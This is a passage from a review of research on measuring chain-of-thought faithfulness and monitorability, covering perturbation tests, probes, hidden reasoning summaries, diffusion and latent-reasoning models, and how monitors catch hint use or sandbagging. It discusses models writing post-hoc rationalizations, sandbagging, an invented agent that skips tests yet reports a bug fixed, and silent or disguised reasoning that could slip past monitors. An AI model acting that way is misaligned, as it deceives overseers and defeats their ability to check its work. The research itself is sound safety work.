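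The 69% figure depends on the version of the data. The version described in the benchmark's paper has 1,183 traces, and only 52% of the unfaithful ones have wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, the wrong-answer rule would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on that version. Angdembay and colleagues accept this and base their argument on the difference between right and wrong answers instead. They couldn't repeat that comparison on the earlier labels because those are no longer available.

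### Why step removal came out backwards

The step-removal score averages how much the answer's probability changes when each step is deleted, and a higher score is meant to indicate a more faithful trace. Its AUROC of 0.349 means that unfaithful traces usually scored higher than faithful ones. This comes mainly from faithful traces with right answers, which averaged only 0.23. The other three groups were close together, averaging 0.37 for faithful traces with wrong answers, 0.40 for unfaithful traces with wrong answers and 0.41 for unfaithful traces with right answers.

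Angdembay and colleagues propose that the score measures how strongly an answer depends on the text, not whether the text is faithful. On their account, a model that really solved a problem can recover from losing a step, while one that wrote a rationalization may not recover.

The low average for faithful right answers fits the first half of this explanation well. The second half is less certain, because honest wrong answers depended on their steps nearly as much as rationalizations did. The numbers would also fit a simpler explanation, that models are less sure of their answers on hard questions, and an uncertain answer changes more when anything is deleted, whatever the reasoning was like.

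To check the result without human labels, Angdembay and colleagues built a second set of traces using hints. They took questions a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with a hint pointing to the right answer. If the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, they counted the trace as unfaithful. The faithful traces came from questions the model had solved unaided. On the algebra questions in this set, step removal was backwards again, scoring 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

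As the researchers point out, this evidence is less independent than it looks, because they chose the faithful traces from questions the model could solve, where their explanation predicts low scores. The unfaithful labels are also noisy. Llama solved 59% of its supposedly hint-dependent problems when it tried once more without the hint, so the hint probably didn't cause some of those switches. Still, the inversion now appears with two different sources of labels, and there is good reason to expect it. Using step removal to certify other detectors would therefore reward them for reproducing the inversion.

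### Probes that did not transfer

Angdembay and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of Llama and Qwen as each model reread its own traces. The probes separated faithful from unfaithful traces with an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen's right answers and about 0.67 for Llama's wrong answers. The results for Qwen's wrong answers and Llama's right answers were not significant, though one of these groups had only 26 unfaithful traces.

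A probe trained on wrong answers and tested on right ones, or the reverse, had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.57, which was indistinguishable from guessing. An unfaithful mistake and a rationalized correct answer may therefore look different inside the model, but the samples are too small to be sure.

They then tested whether probes trained on constructed cases would recognize the cases that people had labeled. In one type of constructed case, they gave a model the correct answer and instructed it to write a convincing derivation. These instructed rationalizations were the easiest kind to detect, and probes detected them in all seven models tested. But the same probes failed on the human-labeled traces, with an average AUROC of 0.43 on Llama's wrong answers.

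Probes trained on the hint-induced traces did somewhat better, averaging 0.62 for Llama's wrong answers, but they failed with Qwen. When the hints came from logic questions instead of math, the probes transferred to some extent for Qwen but not for Llama.

The cleanest and most convenient construction had the least in common with what the annotators called unfaithful, which matters for anyone who tests a detector on constructed examples. But the annotators may have been labeling something other than unfaithfulness, in which case the failure to transfer would be evidence against their labels rather than against the construction.

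The probes picked up something the judge missed. On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores and the judge's were almost uncorrelated, and averaging them raised the AUROC from 0.60 for the judge alone to 0.70. That result comes from 144 traces of one model.

### Could the annotators see which answers were wrong?

An annotator who knows that an answer is wrong may read the reasoning more suspiciously. If that happened here, the labeling would explain part of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues raise this objection themselves and think it plausible that the annotators could see whether answers were correct.

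They reply that the difference between right and wrong answers stays the same when they use the benchmark's separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness instead of the four groups. The step-removal inversion and the success of probes also reappear in the hint-induced traces, which had no annotators and where every answer was right. They add that biased labels wouldn't explain why a probe succeeds on wrong answers when the other measures fail. They concede that unfaithfulness may be concentrated in wrong answers only in this benchmark.

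The yes-or-no label doesn't help much because it comes from the same annotation process and matches the four groups in 96% of cases, so it would carry the same bias. The hint-induced traces address this concern better, but they support the inversion and not the 0.696 figure.

The benchmark's instruction sheet is some evidence against the objection. It tells annotators to read the question, the reasoning and the final answer, doesn't mention the correct answer, and says that the task is not about correctness. But two experts would know or work out many of the answers anyway, particularly in algebra. The results within each group are safer. Harsher labels for all wrong answers wouldn't alone produce the judge's 0.679 or step removal's 0.333, because each figure comes from comparing answers that are all wrong or all right.

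### Consistency instead of faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A typical test changes the input or the reasoning and checks whether the model's outputs are still consistent with each other, but it doesn't examine how the model reached its answer.

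A model could pass a consistency test and still be unfaithful. Suppose it produces answers through one set of parameters and explanations through another, and training has made the two match. Its explanations would be consistent with its answers but would not describe what produced them.

Parcalabescu and Frank showed how little the tests have in common by running eight of them on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

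GPT-2, a much weaker model, is an even clearer case. On that task it scored 100% on the hint test and on paraphrasing, and 0% on early answering, filler text and adding mistakes. The scores split this way because GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to the text, and some of the tests treat a stable answer as a sign of faithfulness while others treat it as a sign of unfaithfulness.

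Parcalabescu and Frank hold that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. However, a model doesn't have to pass the tests that edit its reasoning to be faithful, because a faithful model can fail them by correcting an inserted mistake.

Parcalabescu and Frank classify even their own measure, CC-SHAP, as a measure of consistency rather than faithfulness, although they consider its comparison of token contributions a step closer to the model's workings. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, or nearly three days for 1,000.

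Jacovi and Goldberg think that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations. If they're right, the labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* record how two careful readers judged the text. The language-model judge's AUROC of 0.782 would then mean that it often agrees with those readers, which is useful to know but isn't the same as detecting unfaithfulness.

### Training on one measure and testing on others

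Some researchers think consistency is worth pursuing in its own right. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats existing tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness as forms of self-consistency and proposes training models to satisfy them. Whether this would make reasoning more faithful depends on whether the tests measure the same property. If they do, training a model to score better on one test should also raise its scores on the others.

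Sun and colleagues ran this experiment with three models, using multiple-choice questions on science and logic. For each question they sampled several chains of thought and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on how the judge identifies an acknowledgment.

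Among the four tests that edit the reasoning, the other scores rose in two-thirds of comparisons. If the scores had moved at random, about half would have risen. The changes were also small, with an average gain across all the measures of 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preference training, on scales that run from 0 to 1 or −1 to 1.

Training on the test that adds mistakes made paraphrasing scores worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the two tests require opposite behavior. A model does well on added mistakes if its answer changes when the text changes, and well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same. A model could in principle do both by responding to changes in meaning and ignoring changes in wording, but training it to respond to added mistakes seems to make it more sensitive to wording as well.

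Unlearning was a more dependable training target. When Sun and colleagues trained models to score better on a version of Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test, scores on the other measures rose in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions, where they excluded one training run. Training on the text-editing tests raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. The two kinds of test seem to share something, which could be faithfulness or a side effect such as answers that are easier to change. Sun and colleagues say they haven't verified that any of the measures is valid.

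They also combined models by adding the weight changes from separate training runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, they merged a version trained on early answering with one trained on filler text. The merged model scored 0.38 on early answering, compared with 0.12 for the original model and at most 0.17 for either version alone. A developer who reported only this score could say that faithfulness had tripled. But the paraphrasing score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, slightly further from the ideal of zero.

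## Open-ended tasks, hidden reasoning and other architectures

Most of the methods so far assume a question with one short answer and reasoning that anyone can read. Much real use of language models has neither. People ask for essays and programs, agents take dozens of actions in a single run, and several companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning. Some newer models don't write their reasoning from left to right, or don't write it in words at all.

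### Answers without a list of options

Perturbation tests check whether editing the reasoning changes the answer or makes it less probable. Both are easy to determine when the answer is a multiple-choice letter. A model assigns a probability to the exact text of an essay too, but that number is almost meaningless. If each of 500 tokens had a probability of 0.8, the essay's probability would be below 10⁻⁴⁸, and an edit to the reasoning could change it several-fold just by making the model more likely to write "but" than "however". A useful test would measure the total probability of all essays that make the same argument, but there is no way to list them all.

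Answer switches have the opposite problem, because two runs almost never produce the same essay and an exact comparison would show a change almost every time. An experimenter could instead compare one feature, such as the essay's recommendation or whether a program passes its tests. But an edit might change every argument but not the recommendation, and two programs can pass the same tests while only one has a security hole. Someone also has to choose the feature, and identifying it in prose usually requires a judge.

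A similar problem arises when the answer is a box drawn around an object in a picture. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) uses automatic overlap scores to measure how far misleading text moves the box. It concludes that a rigorous test of faithfulness would need people to annotate whether the image or the text drove each decision. Annotators may not be able to tell which of the two did.

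The edits are also harder to make. *LIFT* takes its false replacement steps from a collection of arithmetic equations and Wikidata facts. It's hard to see what a false replacement would be for a step like "I'll open with the strongest objection". Gradient shares work on an answer of any length, and Jia and colleagues applied them to repaired code. But the loss is summed over the whole program, so hard-to-predict variable names can outweigh a design decision that takes five tokens.

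### One run, many decisions

Suppose an agent has to fix a web shop that charges some customers twice. It makes 40 decisions, including these four. We invented the example, so we can say what caused each one.

| Decision | Written reason | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the payment file first | The error log names it | The error log |
| Add a lock instead of rewriting the function | A lock is simpler | A code comment saying the lead developer likes locks |
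| Skip the slow tests | They don't involve payments | One of them had failed earlier |
| Report that the bug is fixed | The agent's notes say the tests pass | Those notes |

If the other 36 decisions are routine and accurately explained, 38 of the 40 reasons are faithful and the run scores 95%. A reviewer would most want to know about the two exceptions, so an average needs weights that someone has to choose.

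The agent did rely on its notes for the last decision, so its written reason is accurate, but the notes are misleading because of the skipped tests. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents can store unfaithful reasoning in memory and carry it forward. Scoring each decision separately would miss this problem.

An experimenter could edit one reason and rerun the agent from that point. *Project Ariadne* (2026) does this by replacing a step with a contradictory one and having the agent regenerate every later step. But an agent that repeats each decision with a probability of 0.9 will make the same next 20 choices in only 12% of unedited reruns. Comparing whole runs would therefore show a difference nearly every time, even if the edit had no effect. Comparing only outcomes would miss the edit's effect whenever the agent reached the same outcome in a different way. Experimenters need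 unedited reruns as a control to measure how much runs vary by chance.

Freezing the run before each decision and testing only the next action avoids the divergence. Testing a run with 40 decisions, ten sentences of reasoning for each and five samples per deleted sentence takes 2,000 model calls. The experimenter also has to restore the files and databases each time, and the test still misses effects that pass through the agent's notes.

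Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested decisions one at a time in simulated Texas Hold'em poker. The study distinguishes whether an agent does what it says it will do from whether that stated decision follows from its reasoning.

The answer to the first question depended almost entirely on how a program extracted the agent's decision from the text. When the program searched for phrases like "should raise", Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted its stated decision 26.4% of the time. When the agent had to write its decision on a labeled line, the rate was 0.7%. The phrase search often picked up an action that the agent had considered and rejected, so the lower figure is the better measure. But it isn't strong evidence of faithfulness, because the agent wrote the labeled line just before the action and only had to copy it.

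For the second question, the agent had to write down its equity (its estimated share of the pot), its pot odds (the share it would have to pay to stay in), a rule and a decision. In one case it gave an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and a rule to raise whenever equity exceeded pot odds by more than 0.05. It then called instead of raising, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Failures to apply the stated rule made up about a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, and 99.5% of these failures were on the cautious side. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the failures, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

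Wang presents the one-sidedness as the most robust finding, because an agent that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions. This argument holds only if the rule called for folding about as often as raising. When the rule calls for a raise, every possible error is cautious, so the 99.5% may mostly reflect how often the rule called for one. The errors also aren't clearly unfaithful, because the agent said why it broke its rule, and the marginal hand it cited may have been the real reason.

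Search agents have a more regular structure. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) divides their runs into blocks of thinking, search queries, retrieved information and a final answer, and builds a framework for measuring the faithfulness of the intermediate steps. The blocks give an evaluator fixed points to compare, which a general-purpose agent's runs may not have.

### Reasoning about images

*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes faithfulness as harder to examine in vision-language models because they have to combine images with text. The hint test still works on multiple-choice questions. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. They put some cues in the text, such as asterisks around an option, and others in the picture, such as a thicker box.

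Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues far more often than other models, whose rate was effectively zero. But even they mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones, and they mentioned cues more often when these pointed to the wrong answer, as text models do with hints. The comparison between models is less reliable because the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning from OpenAI's o4-mini and prompted Gemini to write out its reasoning in its final answer.

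Perturbation tests face a more basic difficulty. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false statement at the start of ten open models' thinking, such as the wrong color for a cap in the photo. They used only questions each model could otherwise answer. On everyday scenes, the models recovered the right answer 50% of the time on average, compared with 86% when a written description replaced the photo.

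Lanham and colleagues' test adds mistakes to a model's reasoning and treats a changed answer as evidence that the model uses that reasoning. By that standard, the same models would look much more faithful when given a photo (50% of answers changed) than a description (14%), though the questions and false statements were identical. With photos, Gemma-4-26B, which recovered from the mistake 84% of the time, would rank as the least faithful of the ten models, and ERNIE-4.5-VL, which recovered 16% of the time, as the most. These differences reflect how readily the models check a claim against the evidence. On everyday scenes, all ten models also recovered less often when the false statement began with "Looking at the image".

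### When only a summary is visible

Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they receive from Claude is a summary, never the raw chain of thought. Many models omit even the summary by default. According to Anthropic's Chinese-language guide, *使用擴展思考進行構建* ("Building with extended thinking"), a different model writes the summary, and the company may change how summaries are written.

Li and colleagues point out that a summary can lose hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can add unsupported claims or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They didn't measure how often this happens. A hint test on summaries therefore measures two models at once. Let *f* be the share of raw traces that credit the hint, *k* the share of those whose summaries keep the credit, and *a* the share of the other traces whose summaries wrongly add one. The observed score is

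*fk* + (1 − *f*)*a*.

Suppose one model credits the hint in 80% of its raw traces, and its summarizer keeps half of those credits. Another model credits the hint in 40%, and its summarizer keeps them all. If neither summarizer adds credits that weren't in the raw traces, both models score 40%, although the first credits the hint twice as often. A company could estimate *k* and *a* from a sample of raw traces and solve for *f*, but outsiders don't have those traces.

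This limits what we can learn from trends. In the 2026 replication on thirty models, GPT-5 was fairly faithful, while the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely credited the hints they followed. All these scores were based on summaries of the models' reasoning, so the drop could come from changes in the models, the summarizer or both.

Many tests also require the experimenter to put edited reasoning back into the model, including those that add mistakes, remove steps or substitute filler text. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes another such test. It forces an answer as soon as the model's private draft ends, then compares this with the answer the model gives when it can write a further explanation first. If the two differ, the draft alone didn't determine the final answer.

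Anthropic returns Claude's thinking in encrypted blocks, which users send back in later turns. For some accounts, the system now reports an error if the user has changed any message before a block. That would rule out Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, which takes reasoning a model wrote when given a hint and moves it to the same question without the hint. Users can still remove a whole block, which might allow a crude test of whether earlier thinking affects later turns.

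Basu and Chakraborty avoid the problem by editing only the visible response, which they present as a way to test closed models. However, a model with hidden reasoning can redo that reasoning on each rerun, so deleting a visible sentence doesn't remove the reasoning behind it. On medical questions, 62% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were a single letter, which left their method nothing to delete. They suggest that such brevity may be the strongest sign of a shortcut, but Young's results show that this model also reasons in a separate trace, so the single letter may have followed reasoning that the test didn't cover.

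### What each family of methods requires

"Short answer" in the last column means the method needs answers that a program can compare, but doesn't need a list of options.

| Method | Raw reasoning | Inserted reasoning | Answer probabilities | Weights or gradients | Labeled traces | Fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Yes | No | No | No | No | Usually |
| Judge that reads the trace | Yes | No | No | No | To check the judge | No |
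| Answers with and without reasoning | No | No | No | No | No | Short answer |
| Text edits, scored by switches | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Short answer |
| Text edits, scored by probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Short answer |
| Entropy under a reference model | Yes | No | From the reference model | No | No | Short answer |
| Attention masks | Yes | No | Yes | Control of attention | No | Short answer |
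| Gradient shares | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Activation patching | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Short answer |
| Probes, VERITAS, circuit graphs | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlearning steps | Yes | No | For the softer score | Yes | No | Yes |

When the raw reasoning is hidden, only comparing the model with and without reasoning works. This comparison requires a way to turn reasoning off, and it gives the least information about what the reasoning contains. The other methods fail in different ways on closed models. An experimenter who can't insert text can't run an edit test, but a judge like the one in *FaithCoT-Bench*, which works from the question, the visible reasoning and the answer, will still produce a normal-looking score from a summary of the reasoning.

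### Encoder-decoder models and models without attention

The table is written for a standard Transformer that generates one token at a time. An encoder-decoder model processes the prompt with one network and generates text with a second, which uses the first network's output through cross-attention. Hint tests, judges and comparisons with and without reasoning work unchanged. Bentham and colleagues ran such a comparison on FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder model. Text edits also work if the edited reasoning is placed at the start of the second network's output. Gradient shares still apply, but probes and circuit graphs need refitting.

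Attention masks need more thought because cross-attention covers only the prompt, so blocking all of it leaves nothing to attend to. The experimenter would have to substitute zeros or a neutral prompt, and the choice could affect the score.

Models such as Mamba carry information from earlier tokens in a running state of fixed size instead of looking back at the tokens themselves. Methods that only read or edit text are unaffected, and Young's hint test included a model that combines Mamba with a Transformer. Gradient shares also work, because every token still has an input embedding. Activation patching can target the running state, but probes and circuit methods need refitting or redesign.

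Attention masks don't work in a pure model of this type, because the prompt and the reasoning reach the answer through the same state and there is no separate connection from prompt to answer to cut. An experimenter could make the model read the reasoning from a blank state, but this amounts to deleting the prompt, which gave different results from masking in the CASE experiments. In a hybrid model, a mask would not block the information that the running state carries from the prompt, so the prompt's direct effect could look smaller than it is.

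### Diffusion models, which can write the answer first

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in an order that usually depends on its confidence. We therefore can't infer from a sentence's position when the model wrote it.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked models to put the answer before the reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 67% in relative terms for Qwen, a standard model, but by at most 14% for LLaDA, a diffusion model. LLaDA filled in the answer at about step 10 of 256 on simple additions and at about step 203 on the hardest formulas, even though the answer came first on the page. A late answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning helped, since LLaDA got almost all of the hardest problems wrong.

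A masked diffusion model can also write its answer before its reasoning. In *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) gave LLaDA a problem about the price of 16 glasses. The correct answer is $64, but by step 10 of 127 the model had written "Solution: 48". By step 20 it had added "$30 + $18 = 48", and it then filled in the earlier lines, including a claim that eight $5 glasses cost "6 * $5 = $30". This reasoning is literally post hoc, and the record of the steps shows it without any probe.

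How often it happens depends on the settings. When LLaDA could fill in blanks anywhere, the answer appeared at step 17 of 128 on average, and accuracy on a sample of grade-school math problems was 53%. When it had to write from left to right, the answer appeared at step 84 and accuracy was 79%.

With a diffusion model, early answering has to check the answer after a given filling-in step instead of at a given position in the text. This takes less compute, because the model already produces probabilities for every blank, including the answer's, at every step. But the results can vary widely with the setup. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked at math problems that LLaDA eventually got right. Halfway through, the right answer had already appeared as the top prediction in 24.2% of cases when the model kept its most confident tokens,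 and in 97.2% when it kept tokens at random. Adding the word "Answer:" near the end raised the 24.2% to 75.8%. An early-answering test could therefore rate the same model as mostly faithful or almost entirely unfaithful. Even the 97.2% doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because halfway through it may already have filled in parts of the last calculation.

Hint tests and judges can be used on diffusion models without changes, although a judge who sees only the finished text can't tell which parts the model wrote first. Text edits need a rule for which tokens stay fixed, because otherwise the model can rewrite the lines before an edit as well as those after it. Methods that use masks or gradients still run, but their results have to be interpreted differently. Jia and colleagues assume that information flows from the reasoning to the answer, but in a diffusion model it can also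 flow from the answer to the reasoning.

Diffusion models could also help with the shortage of labeled traces. Horvitz and colleagues fixed the answer in advance and had the model fill in the reasoning, which produces traces that are post-hoc by construction. Detectors trained on these traces probably wouldn't recognize naturally occurring post-hoc reasoning, since Angdembay and colleagues' instructed rationalizations transferred poorly.

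### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models feed their internal activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a word. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) notes that the resulting vectors have no inherent meaning as text. This leaves no written reasoning to judge or edit, and a hint test can show that the model followed a hint but not whether it said so. Probes, patching and gradients still apply, but they measure the vectors' effects, not whether a written account is true.

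Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, therefore ask instead whether the model's answer follows the required reasoning path and whether the vectors contribute to it. One of their tasks describes a network of links in words and asks which of two points can be reached. They changed a link so that the other point became the right answer, then checked whether a model that had previously been right changed its answer.

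A small GPT-2 model that reasoned in words showed this responsiveness 72.5% of the time. A version trained with COCONUT, a method that gradually replaces written steps with vectors, showed it only 16.6% of the time, despite having the highest accuracy on the original questions. During part of its training, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The model was probably learning shortcuts that happened to work on the original questions.

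Jin and colleagues also replaced all the vectors with noise and counted how often the answer changed in two models trained on the same math problems, one with two options per question and one with open-ended answers. As training went on, the noise changed fewer answers in the two-option version and more in the open-ended one. Part of the gap between the two rates is expected, because a model reduced to guessing between two options would still repeat its original answer about half the time, but that doesn't explain why the trends run in opposite directions. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the answers were becoming less dependent on the vectors.

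*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which covers models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, states that standard faithfulness tests don't apply because nobody can manipulate the latent reasoning. That seems too strong, since anyone with the weights can overwrite the activations. Choosing replacement values is harder. In a version of Llama trained with CODI, another vector-based method, Jin and colleagues found that replacing the vectors with their averages changed 0.4% of answers, while replacing them with noise changed 1.4% and replacing them with zeros changed 36.9%.

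## Measuring monitorability in place of faithfulness

People who oversee an AI agent usually worry about particular behaviors, such as cheating on tests. They can catch cheating without a complete account of how the agent made every decision. This is the main argument for measuring monitorability, which is how well an observer, called a monitor, can use what it sees to predict particular aspects of a model's behavior.

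*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that OpenAI cares about faithfulness only to the extent that it affects monitorability. The paper argues that faithfulness is stricter than oversight requires and "operationally hard or impossible to measure".

### How the two come apart

Reasoning can be unfaithful and still easy to monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 while writing out a long multiplication. The trace is incomplete, but any monitor that can compute 2 × 2 can follow it. In an example from METR, the prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it was supposed to multiply 8 and 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The claim about the dream is false, but a monitor could easily detect that the answer didn't come from solving the original problem.

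Reasoning can also be faithful but hard to monitor. Suppose an agent writing encryption code reasons, "I'll reuse one random number for every message, because that's simpler," and reuses the number for exactly that reason. With many encryption methods, this lets an attacker recover the messages, but a monitor without this knowledge will miss the flaw.

Li and colleagues found a real case in which a monitor failed despite having all the relevant information. They had DeepSeek-14B look for security holes in code, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade its analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its accuracy was 42%, below the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. In one analysis, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this unanimously,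 but it is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

Li and colleagues also have some evidence that the written reasoning reflected the model's computation. When they removed an internal direction associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This evidence is suggestive at best, so the example shows that monitors can fail but doesn't establish that the reasoning was faithful.

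In their other case study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the prompt cited an authority. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may not have helped the monitor. To show that a monitor succeeds because of the chain of thought, researchers need to compare it with a monitor that can't read the chain of thought.

### Clues that a model has to work out in writing

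Simple hint tests give the model the answer outright, so it has little need to write about the hint. METR's 2025 experiment used 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue is an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. One of the two writers mentions that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer, so the model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and the target is 15.

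METR tested which clues required a chain of thought by asking each model to solve them without any reasoning and estimating the probability it gave to the right answer. A clue counted as requiring a chain of thought if that probability was 1% or less, and as trivial if it was 99% or more. The three hints that METR copied from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model.

METR examined 21,272 traces in which the model couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three were plausibly unfaithful, and METR thinks even those may be labeling errors. It used a relaxed definition, under which a trace counted as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. The dream example would count as faithful under this definition. Under a strict definition that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful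 even on complex clues.

The design accounts for part of this result, because a model that can't solve a clue silently but gets the right answer has probably used the text to work the clue out. But the model could have written those steps in a form that no reader would recognize, or solved the clue internally, a little at a time, while writing at length about the original problem. The experiment is good evidence that the models rarely did either. The true number of unfaithful traces could still be higher than three, because METR hand-checked only the traces that its judge, OpenAI's o3, had labeled unfaithful.

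METR also had o3 act as a detector, which is closer to what an overseer needs. The detector read the problem, the reasoning and the answer without being told whether there had been a clue. It caught 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% of the traces that used a clue even when the clue was trivial, though models often failed to acknowledge trivial clues.

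The test may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. The traces with clues came from problems the model had failed in all ten attempts, while the others came from problems it had solved at least once. The detector could do well by flagging traces where the model failed to solve the problem but still gave the right answer. That signal would be weaker if the model could write a convincing derivation.

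False alarms would also be a problem if misbehavior is rare. If 100 of 100,000 runs involve misbehavior, a monitor with METR's rates would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 other runs, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real.

The experiment is less informative about reasoning that a model can do silently, and newer models can do much more of it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any steps, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model like this could presumably solve the pasta puzzle without writing anything. Some misbehavior, such as copying a test's expected output into a program, doesn't take much reasoning anyway.

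### How OpenAI scores a monitor

OpenAI developed a set of monitorability evaluations in 2025 and released most of the datasets in April 2026. There are three types:

- Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell when the change affected the model's behavior.
- Process evaluations concern how the model reached its answer, for example on competition math problems.
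- Outcome-property evaluations concern a property of the result, and include a set of impossible coding tasks.

The score for all three is called g-mean², which in its basic form is

share of positive cases the monitor catches × share of negative cases it clears.

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

Intervention evaluations need an adjustment because a model may give the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 21 runs with the hint and 6 without. The hint's effect is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so the hint caused about 0.50/0.70, or 71%, of the hinted answers. The adjustment avoids penalizing a monitor for not flagging the other 29%. It doesn't rely on Chen and colleagues' assumption that accidental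 switches spread evenly over the options, but it requires 60 runs per question.

Noise can still produce a false trend. OpenAI originally kept every question on which the hint appeared to have a positive effect, but about half of the questions with no real effect will appear to have a positive one by chance. During one reinforcement learning run, monitorability appeared to fall on an evaluation of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately gives wrong answers. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was being marked down for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

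To fix this, they now use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether a question shows a clear effect, and calculate the score from the other 12. They report a result only if at least 10% of the questions show a positive effect. Under this rule, the sandbagging scores from about step 600 onward are too unreliable to report. Monitorability shares the hint test's limitation here, because nobody can measure how well a monitor detects a behavior the model no longer shows.

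### Shorter reasoning as a comparison

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in three open models before and after training them to reason more briefly. It measured monitorability with OpenAI's intervention method, using two kinds of influence: users' preferences and, in medical questions, misleading remarks such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer".

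For faithfulness, they measured whether the reasoning helps another model predict what the tested model will do on a similar question. If *a*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the reasoning and *a*₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

A predictor that improves from 70% to 80% has closed a third of the gap to perfect accuracy, so the score is 0.33.

This faithfulness score fell significantly in 11 of 15 training settings, while monitorability was mostly preserved except under very heavy compression. The score fell mainly because the models became less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and almost nobody else, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After one version of the training, it still emphasized glucose but predicted diabetes in about half of its answers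 for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal levels. Its faithfulness score on that task fell from 77% to 12%.

No explanation could have helped the predictor anticipate an erratic model's answers, so it is debatable how much of this drop is unfaithfulness. A monitor looking for the influence of a colleague's opinion doesn't have this problem, because it only has to recognize that influence in the trace it is reading. Acknowledging the influence also takes just one sentence, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues note, and one sentence can remain even in a heavily compressed trace. Monitorability might fall more for behaviors that take longer to describe.

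### Two proxies, and what changes them

OpenAI's November 2026 study used two proxies that don't depend on a monitor. The first is no-CoT capability, which is how well a model performs without written reasoning. A model that performs well this way has less need to write its reasoning down. The second is CoT controllability, which is how well a model can control what its reasoning looks like. A highly controllable chain of thought is a concern because the model could disguise the reasoning it writes.

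OpenAI found that no-CoT capability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model has only learned to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. One plausible reason is that text often gives a result without the working. To predict the number at the end of a textbook problem, a model has to do some of the calculation internally.

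The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish their own evidence. Perplexity itself may not be the cause, since developers usually lower it with more data and larger models, either of which could improve silent reasoning in other ways.

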